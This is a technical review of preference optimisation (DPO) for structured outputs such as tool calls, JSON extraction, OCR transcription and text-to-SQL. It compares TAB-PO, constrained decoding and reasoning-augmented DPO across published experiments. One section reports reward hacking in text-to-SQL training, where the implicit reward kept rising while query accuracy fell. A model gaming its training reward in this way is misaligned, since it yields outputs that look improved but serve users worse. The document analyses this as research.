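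Their refusal experiment shows how much harm poorly chosen pairs can do. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The equivalent mistake in tool use would be to rank two correct calls by a minor criterion such as spacing.

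Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term largely stopped the chosen outputs from losing probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

*GAW-PO* (2026) tries to deal with the inner product directly. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and protects the token if the gradients point the same way.

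### Gradient dilution

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, argue that DPO has another problem with near-identical JSON, which they call gradient dilution. Most of the tokens are punctuation and field names, and they claim DPO spreads its updates over these instead of concentrating on the few that decide whether the output is correct. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on clinical dialogue, makes a similar criticism of DPO in general.

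The claim can't apply to tokens before the first difference, because they have the same context in both outputs and cancel exactly in the DPO loss. Fodeh and colleagues acknowledge this in their mathematical appendix and say that dilution occurs at and after the first difference. In the weather pair, the only text from that point on is the unit, a closing quotation mark and two braces.

After the point where the two outputs differ, even identical tokens have different contexts. A brace that follows `celsius` has a slightly different gradient from one that follows `fahrenheit`, so the two gradients don't fully cancel. How much remains depends on where the difference falls. In SciERC, a collection of scientific texts and one of the datasets on which Fodeh and colleagues tested their method, correct outputs run from 116 to 3,112 tokens. A wrong label in the first record of a long output could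 have thousands of tokens after it, while the same error in the last record would have only a few.

The appendix then argues from the number of tokens, since formatting tokens far outnumber those that carry the scored decision. Fodeh and colleagues put the deciding tokens at about 20.0% of the output in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. However, this count overstates the problem, because a token's gradient also depends on the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a closing brace a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log-probability pushes the brace's logit up by only 0.01. At the unit, where the two outputs differ, the same calculation pushes the logit for `celsius` up by 1 and the logit for `fahrenheit` down by 1. It would take about 100 such braces to match the push on `celsius`, even if the braces in the rejected output cancelled none of the braces' combined push.

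The balance could change later in training. Making any token of the rejected output less likely, including the braces after the wrong value, reduces the DPO loss. The gradients from those braces grow as the braces become less likely, and because the model uses the same weights for both outputs, the braces after the right value may become less likely too.

Fodeh and colleagues found that under DPO and several of its variants, a visible share of the updates went to JSON formatting, while their own method shifted more of them to the tokens that make an output right or wrong. This confirms that some dilution occurs, but not that it makes the model less accurate.

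The researchers came closest to testing how dilution affects accuracy when they added extra weight for the tokens in labels, quoted text and links to their method. This raised F1 by 0.4 to 1.5 points on PV-Miner and by 0.1 to 0.7 on SciERC. F1 combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. The gains are small for a direct remedy, although the rest of the method may already have dealt with much of the dilution.

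Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on chat data in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. They removed the 50 or so most frequent kinds of token from the DPO score but left them in the context. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.4% to 53.1%. Masking 50 random kinds of token gave 50.2%, but this is a weak control because random entries in a large vocabulary seldom appear in a response.

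The result was also very sensitive to the size of the mask. Masking about 25 kinds of token gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If frequent tokens were simply diluting the signal, removing 25 of them should have helped a little. The method looks unsafe for tool calls without changes. One mask that Saini and colleagues list for the Qwen2.5 tokeniser includes the digits 0 to 5, so it would remove the deciding token from a pair that differs only in whether a quantity is 1 or 2.

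### Masking in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers excluded header and termination tokens, the special markers around a message, from the DPO loss for both the chosen and rejected responses. When those tokens were included, models sometimes repeated text at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. The developers hypothesised that this happened because DPO was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once.

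A header that opens both responses has the same context in each, so its gradients would cancel exactly even without a mask. A termination token follows two different responses, so its gradients don't cancel, and masking it changes the update.

The developers also added an SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the response's probability from falling. Other methods from around the time of DPO had similar terms. For example, the SLiC-HF and RRHF losses both include the log-probability of a good response, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

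The Llama 3 developers kept only pairs in which annotators had marked one response as "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This filter is based on quality, so it does not necessarily remove pairs with similar wording, such as a Celsius call and a Fahrenheit call where one is clearly better. Only 5.9% of the preference comparisons concerned reasoning and tools, and the report describes the benefits of both changes to the loss without giving scores for them. The report is therefore better evidence of what the developers did than of what works for tool calls.

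### How TAB-PO works

TAB-PO (token-adaptive barrier preference optimisation) changes both the preference pairs and the loss. It starts from an SFT model, which also serves as the reference model. The chosen output in each pair is the correct set of records.

About 40% of the pairs come from ambiguities that experts identified while reviewing annotations. For the rest, Fodeh and colleagues look for the SFT model's own confusions:

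1. They run the SFT model on validation examples and match its records with the correct ones by the text each record quotes.
2. They count how often the model gives each wrong label in place of each correct one.
3. They pick a record from a correct output, favouring labels that the model often gets wrong.
4. They replace its label with a wrong one, chosen in proportion to how often the model made that mistake.

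For example, a clinician writes "No worries!" in a message. The correct label for these words is `PartnershipProvider`, but the rejected output has the same quotation labelled `PartnershipPatient`. Other rejected outputs omit a record, add an unsupported one or change a link between records. All of them are valid under the schema.

Chen and Yuille prove that, under random sampling, DPO's average first step points in the same direction as SFT's. Choosing mistakes in proportion to how often they occur brings the pairs close to that sampling. TAB-PO departs from it by favouring error-prone records and leaving out malformed outputs.

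The loss adds a second term to DPO:

$$L_{\text{TAB-PO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) + \lambda \, \frac{\sum_t g_t \big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

The gate *g_t* is 1 if the model gives token *t* of the correct output a probability below a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The added term is therefore an SFT loss averaged over only the tokens with probabilities below τ. In the standard configuration for the ablations, τ is 0.87 and both λ and β are 0.5.

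In the weather call, `celsius` has a probability of 0.6, which is below the threshold for the added term, while a brace at 0.99 is above it. If `celsius` is the only token below the threshold, it gets the whole added term. Fodeh and colleagues' ordinary SFT loss averages over every output token, so `celsius` would get a thirtieth of the weight in a 30-token call. When TAB-PO training begins, the DPO term pushes the `celsius` logit up by 0.25 and the added term pushes it up by 0.20, so the two are about equally strong.

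The added SFT term also applies to tokens that cancel in the DPO loss, such as a tool name that both calls share. If the model's prediction of the name is uncertain, the gate selects the name and the SFT term raises its probability.

### Results on PV-Miner and SciERC

Fodeh and colleagues compared TAB-PO with DPO and five variants on six models, averaging three runs with different random seeds. In PV-Miner, the model gives each passage a broad code and a narrower sub-code. In SciERC, it identifies scientific entities, the relations between them, and mentions that refer to the same thing. The table shows the change in F1, in points, relative to the SFT model.

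| Model | DPO, codes | DPO-Positive, codes | IPO, codes | TAB-PO, codes | DPO, relations | TAB-PO, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −22.3 | +5.4 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | +0.3 | −66.4 | +3.9 | +0.5 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.3 | −0.1 | −75.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.1 | −3.6 | −12.0 | +5.4 | +2.7 | +15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | −1.6 | −34.0 | +4.5 | −0.2 | +8.3 |
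| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.4 | +3.4 | −43.8 | +6.6 | −1.3 | +4.0 |

Plain DPO added almost nothing on average, losing 0.6 points on PV-Miner codes and gaining 0.6 on SciERC relations. TAB-PO improved on SFT in 41 of 42 combinations of model and measure. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model's score for quoting the right text in PV-Miner, which fell by 0.6 points.

TAB-PO's largest average gains were on SciERC, with 7.9 points for identifying relations and 10.1 for linking mentions of the same thing. The entity score rose by only 1.2 points, but it compares only the set of entity types found in each text. The SFT models already scored about 90 on it, which left little room for improvement.

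The cause of IPO's collapse on PV-Miner is unclear. IPO doesn't always fail on JSON, since it stayed within 1.5 points of SFT on SciERC relations for every model. An unsuitable setting for PV-Miner seems more likely than a basic flaw in the loss. If so, the other methods may not have had their best settings either, which makes the comparison less convincing.

Fodeh and colleagues also report that their 70-billion-parameter model beat the strongest proprietary models they tested on all four SciERC measures. It appears from their figures that the model already did so after SFT alone, so the result supports fine-tuning on the task rather than preference pairs in particular.

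### Hard negatives or extra supervised learning?

TAB-PO adds both hard negatives and an SFT-like term, so its gains could come from either. The ablations on Llama-3.2-3B help separate their effects. The next table shows F1 as λ, the weight of the SFT-like term, increases. Plain DPO has no such term, so it serves as the λ = 0 case if its pairs and other settings were the same.

| Training | PV-Miner codes | PV-Miner sub-codes | SciERC relations |
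|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.1 | 69.6 | 38.7 |
| Plain DPO | 74.8 | 70.7 | 39.6 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 0.1 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 45.0 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 0.5 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| TAB-PO, λ = 2 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

Even a small weight brings most of the improvement, and larger weights raise scores further. Changes to the preference side matter less. Replacing the standard rejected outputs with ones based on the experts' judgement lowered F1 by an average of 0.75 points on PV-Miner and 1.26 on SciERC. Halving β or raising it by half moved the score for codes by about 0.6 points. This suggests that most of TAB-PO's advantage comes from extra supervised learning on uncertain tokens.

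The results for DPO-Positive support this interpretation. It penalises falls in the chosen output's probability, which should help if likelihood displacement is the main problem. On PV-Miner codes it did slightly better than plain DPO on average, but no better than SFT. TAB-PO's added term goes further, because it keeps raising the probability of uncertain tokens even when they are already more likely than they were after SFT. Fodeh and colleagues instead argue that a penalty on the whole output can miss drops in the probability of individual tokens, which also fits the scores.

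In one ablation, lowering the threshold τ to 0.25 restricted the added term to tokens with a probability below 0.25. The score for codes dropped to 61.6, although it should have returned to plain DPO's 74.8 if this change had nearly switched the term off. One possible reason is that the term averages over the selected tokens, so it puts its full weight on the few with the lowest probability, some of which may be annotation errors. The plain DPO run may also have used different settings, which would make it a poor substitute for a run with the term's weight set to zero.

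Some evidence also suggests that the pairs help. Using three rejected outputs per input instead of one raised F1 by an average of 3.1 points on PV-Miner, but by only 0.6 on SciERC. However, if each rejected output forms a separate pair, the model also trains on the correct output three times as often, and the added term applies each time.

TAB-PO is good evidence that SFT models can still improve on these tasks, but weak evidence that they need preference pairs to do so, because its ablations don't include a run with the gated SFT term and no rejected outputs.

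## Invalid and endlessly repeating output

The rejected outputs in TAB-PO were all valid under the schema, so they could only teach a model to prefer right content to wrong content. Developers can also use DPO against outputs that no program can read, such as broken JSON or a response that repeats one line until it reaches the length limit. For broken JSON, constrained decoding is an alternative that needs no training.

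### How constrained decoding works

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe constrained decoding as a loop that runs once for every token:

1. The decoder updates its position in the schema. In the weather call, for example, it may have just opened the value of `unit`.
2. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format. Here, these are the ones that begin `celsius` or `fahrenheit`.
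3. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
4. The decoder sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the others to sum to one.
5. It samples a token and adds it to the output. The loop ends when the model picks the token that marks the end.

Suppose the model gives `celsius` a probability of 0.6, `fahrenheit` 0.3 and invalid values such as `C` the remaining 0.1. After the fourth step, the probability of `celsius` rises to 0.67 and that of `fahrenheit` to 0.33. The schema violation can no longer happen, but the wrong unit has become slightly more likely.

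If the decoder enforces every rule in the schema and the output finishes before the token limit, the output will be valid. Enforcing the schema doesn't ensure that a permitted value is correct or that the user needed a tool call. It also can't stop a model from repeating itself inside a free-text field, because a string of any length is valid unless the schema sets a maximum.

### Coverage and effects on quality

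Constrained decoding only works for schemas that the software supports. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks on about 10,000 real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. The closed systems from OpenAI and Google usually had the lowest coverage, but they were very reliable on the schemas they accepted. The frameworks have probably improved since these tests in January 2025, but in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), the script that turns schemas into grammars still failed on some of them.

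Constrained decoding can produce very large gains where it works. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B wrote schema-valid calls on BFCL 67.0% of the time without constraints and 100% of the time with them. Its function-calling accuracy rose from 59.5% to 80.9%, because a malformed call scores zero even if its values are correct. With constraints, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8%, compared with 45.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one without them. An experiment meant to show that DPO improves tool calls therefore needs a baseline that uses constrained decoding. Otherwise, developers might have been able to get the same gain without training.

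The evidence on whether constraints make the content worse is mixed. Geng and colleagues found that constraints improved accuracy on other tasks by up to 4%. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the opposite with three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema, instead of just asking for JSON in the prompt, raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers produced without an enforced schema were in JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

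In a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote valid calls for all 200 requests with or without constraints, but the constraints cut the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one case, the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This looks like a problem with how this model and decoder handled one field, so the size of the drop may not be typical. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also reports errors of meaning in correctly formatted output, and finds that the gap between valid and correct output depends on model size.

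SFT can do better than constrained decoding if the training data is good. In *STAGE* (2026), a model fine-tuned to turn documents into JSON scored 3.0 points higher on schema validity than constrained decoding, and 36.2 points higher on exact match than before fine-tuning. But training on three other datasets with the same settings lowered schema validity by 6.8 to 47.9 points. Constrained decoding also added about 9% to the median response time, although Geng and colleagues found that one framework made generation faster by skipping ahead where the schema allowed only one continuation.

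### DPO and schema compliance

Few experiments directly measure how much DPO adds to schema compliance after SFT. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes two main ways to get schema-compliant JSON, constrained decoding and training, and its main example of training is reinforcement learning.

Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) ran the closest test in *MeXtract*, where they trained three small Qwen2.5 models to extract facts about datasets from scientific papers. They made the rejected outputs for DPO by damaging correct records. They removed commas, swapped double quotation marks for single ones, converted some records to Markdown, and broke the schema's limits on the length of values.

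DPO raised F1 from 63.7 to 64.4 for the smallest model, from 68.6 to 69.7 for the middle one and from 73.1 to 73.2 for the largest. These differences are small, and Alyafeai and colleagues, who call them a clear advantage, give no measure of random variation. The scores also don't show whether the models produced valid JSON more often. Each model had up to three attempts at a paper and only the final result was scored, so retries would have hidden many of the broken records.

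The earlier calculation with three possible calls would predict a small gain. If a model rarely writes malformed JSON, training it on pairs that reject malformed JSON can remove few errors. The damage was also mostly artificial, although Alyafeai and colleagues based some of it on errors seen in earlier runs.

### Loops in transcribed documents

DPO has worked better against endless repetition, which a grammar can't prevent. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, into JSON with separate fields for the header, main text, footer and margin. Sometimes a model repeated a word or phrase until it reached the token limit. These loops make the output useless and slow down other requests on the same machine. They also leave the JSON unfinished, so preventing them makes more outputs valid.

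Cardoso and colleagues first used SFT on five vision-language models. They then built preference pairs from 23,726 pages:

1. Four of the fine-tuned models transcribed each page. With the reference transcription, that gave five candidates per page.
2. Two large models judged every candidate on completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the JSON format. A human review found one judge more consistent, so the researchers kept only its scores.
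3. They formed all ten possible pairs for each page, 237,260 in total, and filtered them down to 49,170. Whenever possible, they kept looping outputs as rejected examples.

The test set had 496 pages. The next table gives the share of pages on which each model looped, with the number of pages in brackets. Quality is the average of two measures of similarity to the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

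| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.01% (5) | 0.40% (2) | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 1.61% (8) | 0.20% (1) | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% (8) | 1.01% (5) | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.23% (16) | 1.41% (7) | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 16.13% (80) | 4.03% (20) | 0.640 | 0.654 |

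Loops became rarer in all five models, which is encouraging. The largest relative fall, 87.6% for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, is a change from eight pages to one. Gemma accounts for 60 of the 82 pages that stopped looping, and the changes for olmOCR and the larger Qwen model could easily be chance. (For olmOCR after DPO, the paper also gives a rate of 0.60%, or three pages.)

The smaller Qwen model's quality fell by 0.026 after DPO, although the abstract describes DPO as preserving or improving quality. Before any fine-tuning, this model looped on only 0.60% of pages, so SFT made loops more common and DPO reversed only part of that increase.

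It's also unclear how independent the test was. Cardoso and colleagues state that they didn't use the benchmark to select models, but they also report choosing the DPO settings partly by "benchmark performance". If they meant the same benchmark, the lowest counts may be somewhat lower than an independent test would give.

After DPO, the models still tended to copy headers, footers or margin notes into the main text field, which produces valid JSON with duplicated content. Cardoso and colleagues added a program that removes exact copies, which dealt with more than 80% of cases, and they plan to use reinforcement learning for the rest.

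### What a rejected loop adds

Each repetition in a loop makes the next one more likely. SFT has little direct effect on this because correct transcriptions seldom contain the same line many times in a row. The model therefore gets almost no training on what should follow such repetition. When the rejected output is a loop, DPO trains on that repetition and lowers the probability of continuing it at each step.

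A small reduction in the probability of each repeated token can be enough to end a loop. Suppose a model in a loop gives each further repeated token a probability of 0.9999. It then has a 61% chance of writing 5,000 more without leaving the loop. If training lowers the probability to 0.999, that chance falls to 0.7%. The effect doesn't compound this way for the Fahrenheit error, because the whole change has to come from a single token.

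The selection of pairs probably matters too. Randomly sampled rejected outputs would have added nothing on average to the first training step, but Cardoso and colleagues deliberately kept outputs that looped. They also appear to have used the same pairs for all five models. Only four models supplied transcriptions, so at least one must have learned only from other models' mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Cardoso and colleagues did not test their method against further SFT on the chosen transcriptions, or against DPO on pairs without loops. They compare their method to unlikelihood training, an older technique that penalises repeated tokens directly and might work as well.

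### Pairs that teach a format, and pairs that break it

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese and showed that DPO can reduce runaway outputs while damaging formatting. After SFT, the larger model often reasoned without ever reaching an answer. DPO cut the share of benchmark outputs that hit the token limit from 24.9% to 12.5%.

In the same benchmark, the model had to reply with only the letter of its answer. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after it, and to 10% after DPO. The developers traced this to their rules for selecting preference pairs, which favoured long responses, required the chosen response to be longer than the rejected one, and didn't reward following instructions. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.3% to 77.4%. The scoring program read the answer from the start of each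 reply, and the developers attribute the drop to the 29 of 84 replies that didn't start with an option letter.

Ant Group's Ling team avoided this problem by pairing chosen and rejected responses that differed only in format, with identical reasoning. Their technical report, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), describes using these pairs in an extra DPO stage for a model that still made formatting mistakes after SFT and ordinary DPO. The team computed the loss only on the formatting tokens, so that training would not penalise good reasoning in a badly formatted response. Llama 3's mask did nearly the reverse, removing certain formatting tokens from the loss and keeping the rest.

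The team measured the effect on seven benchmarks with specific formatting requirements:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After formatting DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

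The formatting stage raised all seven scores, by 2.1 points on average, and reversed the small losses that ordinary DPO had caused on the last two. The biggest gain, on GaoKao, may be only six more correct answers, because the three GaoKao scores are consistent with a test of 91 questions.

These scores measure formatting only indirectly, by whether a grader could read the answers. The team also didn't try SFT on the well-formatted responses, the obvious alternative. Still, the result is the most direct evidence that DPO can fix formatting without lowering accuracy.

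### Pairs in which both outputs are valid

Constrained decoding can cause errors that DPO might then correct. In *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, Šakota and West (2025) extracted facts from text as subject, relation and object, where every name had to appear in a knowledge base of 2.6 million entities. When one text mentioned Carol Dollard, who wasn't in the knowledge base, the constrained model attributed the fact to Carol Douglas instead of leaving it out.

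Šakota and West's method, BoostCD, runs a model with and without constraints and trains a second model to combine the two results. This supervised step eliminated such mistaken identities in a sample of 50 Wikipedia texts. They then applied DPO with about 600 texts to adapt the second model to more natural writing. Two older extraction models supplied the candidate outputs, and GPT-4 picked the better one.

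On synthetic text like the original training data, DPO barely changed F1, which went from 52.4 to 52.3. On the 50 Wikipedia texts, F1 rose from 19.3 to 34.9, but the 95% confidence intervals, about 10 to 12 points either way, overlap. A version of F1 that weights every relation equally rose from 13.5 to 20.9, and its intervals don't overlap. The improvement is probably real, but Šakota and West didn't test whether SFT on the 600 chosen outputs would have achieved it too.

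The results also suggest that DPO didn't teach the model to respect the knowledge base. If it had, the model should have depended less on constrained decoding. On the synthetic text, turning constraints off lowered F1 by 2.2 points before DPO and 2.3 after. That isn't surprising, because both older models had used constrained decoding, so no preference pair included an invalid output.

### Choosing β for heading extraction

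Even well-chosen preference pairs can ruin structured output if β is too low. In *PrivSTRUCT*, Silva, Mahanti and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to find the headings in privacy policies and tag each as a main heading or a subheading. The chosen outputs came from GPT-5. Most of the rejected outputs were Llama's answers that differed from GPT-5's, as they did in 71.4% of 8,418 passages.

The model collapsed and no longer found meaningful headings when β was 0.1, the default in the software used. Training was still unstable at 0.2, and 0.4 worked best. With a higher β, a smaller margin is enough to reduce the loss, so the model stays closer to the reference model.

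Likelihood displacement could explain the collapse, though Silva and colleagues didn't track the probability of the chosen outputs. They also skipped SFT, so GPT-5's answers may have been unlikely under the reference model from the start. Fine-tuning the model on those answers first might therefore have lowered the best β.

The researchers had no correct answers to score against, so they compared the spacing and number of the DPO model's headings with those from GPT-5 and the original Llama. In their own review of 75 policies, they preferred GPT-5's headings for 50.7%, the DPO model's for 42.7% and the original Llama's for the rest.

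## Database queries checked by execution

A database query is easier to judge than a list of headings because a program can run it and compare the records it returns with the correct ones. Developers working on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL database query, can therefore label thousands of preference pairs for DPO without asking people which output is better. DPO has helped little when models write only the query, but much more when they also write out their reasoning.

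### How execution labels a pair

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, use the example of a table called `Orders`, which lists each order's ID, customer, date, year and amount. To find out how many orders customers placed in 2023, a program can run

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

Suppose a model writes two other queries. The first counts the orders dated from January 1 to December 31, 2023. It looks different from the query above but returns the same number, so it is correct. The second replaces `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`, which counts customers instead of orders. It runs without an error but returns too small a number if any customer ordered more than once. The two queries make a preference pair, with the second as the rejected output.

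Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, built their pairs in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on questions with correct queries.
2. They sampled 16 outputs from that model for each training question.
3. They ran every query and marked it correct only if its results completely matched those of the dataset's own query.
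4. They picked one correct and one incorrect output at random, and dropped any question whose outputs were all correct or all wrong.

The experiments mainly used BIRD, a benchmark that covers 95 large databases. Its 9,428 training questions produced only about 1,500 to 2,500 preference pairs. For at least a fifth of the questions, none of the 16 samples was correct, so the hardest questions contributed no pairs.

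Execution labels contain some errors. In a small database where nobody ordered twice, a query that counts customers instead of orders would return the right number and pass as correct. Such accidental matches are a bigger risk in Spider, an older and easier benchmark with about 2,000 rows per database, than in BIRD, which has 549,000. *Progress-SQL* (2026) guards against them with test-suite accuracy, which runs each query on several versions of the database, but Spider has these versions only for its development set. On BIRD, Liu and colleagues had some correct queries marked wrong because running many at once made them time out. The dataset's own queries can also be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread mistakes in a subset of BIRD's development questions.

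### Ten models, with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of each of ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. One version wrote only the query, while the other also explained step by step which tables to join, which conditions to apply and what to count. BIRD doesn't include such explanations, so GPT-4o-mini was given the correct query for each training question and wrote 16 explanations. Both versions then went through SFT and DPO.

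The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD's 1,534 development questions, in percent. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Model | Query only, SFT | Query only, DPO | With reasoning, SFT | With reasoning, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-llm-7b | 51.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
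| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Deepseek-coder-6.7b | 60.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 57.0 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 60.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| CodeS-7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| CodeS-15B | 58.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 61.1 |

Without reasoning, DPO lowered accuracy for six of the ten models, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Drops this small could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that DPO had no clear effect. With reasoning, DPO raised accuracy for all ten models, by 2.6 points on average.

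Adding reasoning to SFT didn't reliably help on its own, leaving five models better and five worse than their query-only versions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.4 with reasoning, then rose to 61.9 after DPO. Compared with query-only SFT, reasoning and DPO together raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

DPO raised the accuracy of all ten query-only models by 0.3 to 1.9 points when they sampled their answers at random instead of decoding greedily. It seems to have made mistakes less likely without often changing the answer from greedy decoding.

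Liu and colleagues tried other ways to improve query-only DPO with Qwen2.5-7B. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 gave a score of 57.6, and raising it to 0.2 gave 57.8, both below the SFT score of 58.8. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen query, a common protection against likelihood displacement, gave 60.0, and replacing DPO with KTO gave 59.8. They also tried taking the preference pairs from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. None of these changes gained as much as 1.5 points over SFT. With reasoning, the same three values of β gave scores between 61.6 and 61.9.

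### Why reasoning might help

Liu and colleagues' main explanation is reward hacking, in which training keeps raising a score while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. In DPO, the score is an output's implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), which measures how much more probable the output is under the trained model than under the reference model. After each pass through the preference pairs, they sampled outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and compared this reward with accuracy. Without reasoning, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with reasoning both levelled off.

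The outputs support this account. After DPO, the share of query-only outputs that could not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, and the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters. In one query, the model wrote the conditions in Chinese, although the training data contained none. In another, it repeated the word "alignment" over and over. When outputs included reasoning, the share that could not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1% after DPO.

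This looks like likelihood displacement, since some of the probability went to text unlike either output in any pair. Liu and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't track the probability of the chosen queries. The 19.6% may also come from a late stage of training. In a separate error analysis of the query-only model, they found only nine new errors involving broken syntax or made-up tables and columns.

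They also argue that reasoning helps a model distinguish right queries from wrong ones. To test this, they checked how often the correct output in a pair had the higher implicit reward. The reasoning model did better, but the test favoured it because the pairs came from its own samples, while the query-only model was tested on queries extracted from those samples.

Their last argument is that DPO with reasoning makes better use of more data. Sampling more outputs per training question, which produces more pairs, kept improving the reasoning model but not the query-only one. This helps decide how many pairs to collect, but it doesn't explain why reasoning makes the difference.

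The main results suggest a further explanation, which is that the reasoning models could already produce more correct answers that they didn't give first, and DPO could make those their first answers. Liu and colleagues also had each model answer 16 times and took the result that most of its queries agreed on. After SFT, this vote beat greedy decoding by an average of 3.1 points with reasoning and 1.4 without. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also raised the accuracy of the vote by an average of 1.6 points.

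*SPFT-SQL* (2025) attributes DPO's weakness to SQL itself, arguing that different queries can return identical results, which weakens the training signal. It also argues that the signal fades when the model is still close to the reference model. Neither explanation fits these experiments well, because the two queries in an execution-labelled pair return different results by construction, and DPO gives a pair less weight only as the margin between its queries grows.

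### How good the reasoning has to be

Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini's explanations helped only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. They had weaker and stronger models write the explanations, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

| Writer of the explanations | After SFT | After DPO | DPO compared with query-only SFT (58.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9 | 59.1 | +0.3 |
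| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 | 60.6 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.4 | 61.9 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 62.5 | +3.7 |

DPO helped every time, so it doesn't depend on a strong teacher. But the 18.2-point gain with the smallest writer mostly reversed the harm its explanations had done during SFT. The last column matters more to a developer choosing a method, and it shows that better explanations still led to a better final model.

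The two versions also differed in the amount of supervised data. The reasoning models were trained on 16 explanations per question, which gave them 16 times as many SFT examples, each about nine times as long as a bare query. The number of preference pairs was about the same.

On Spider, the benefit was smaller. Liu and colleagues trained three models, and DPO improved the versions that used reasoning by 1.4 to 3.3 points. These versions finished only 0.5 to 0.7 points above query-only SFT, because reasoning had lowered their SFT scores. Spider's training questions were also so easy for the models that they yielded only 100 to 300 preference pairs.

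### Errors that DPO fixed

Liu and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's errors on BIRD into 17 types and counted how many DPO corrected. The table shows some of them.

| Error after SFT | Fixed without reasoning | Fixed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring missing or duplicate values | 3 of 31 | 12 of 30 |
| Joining tables on the wrong key | 12 of 77 | 18 of 56 |
| Counting, summing or grouping wrongly | 5 of 75 | 12 of 66 |
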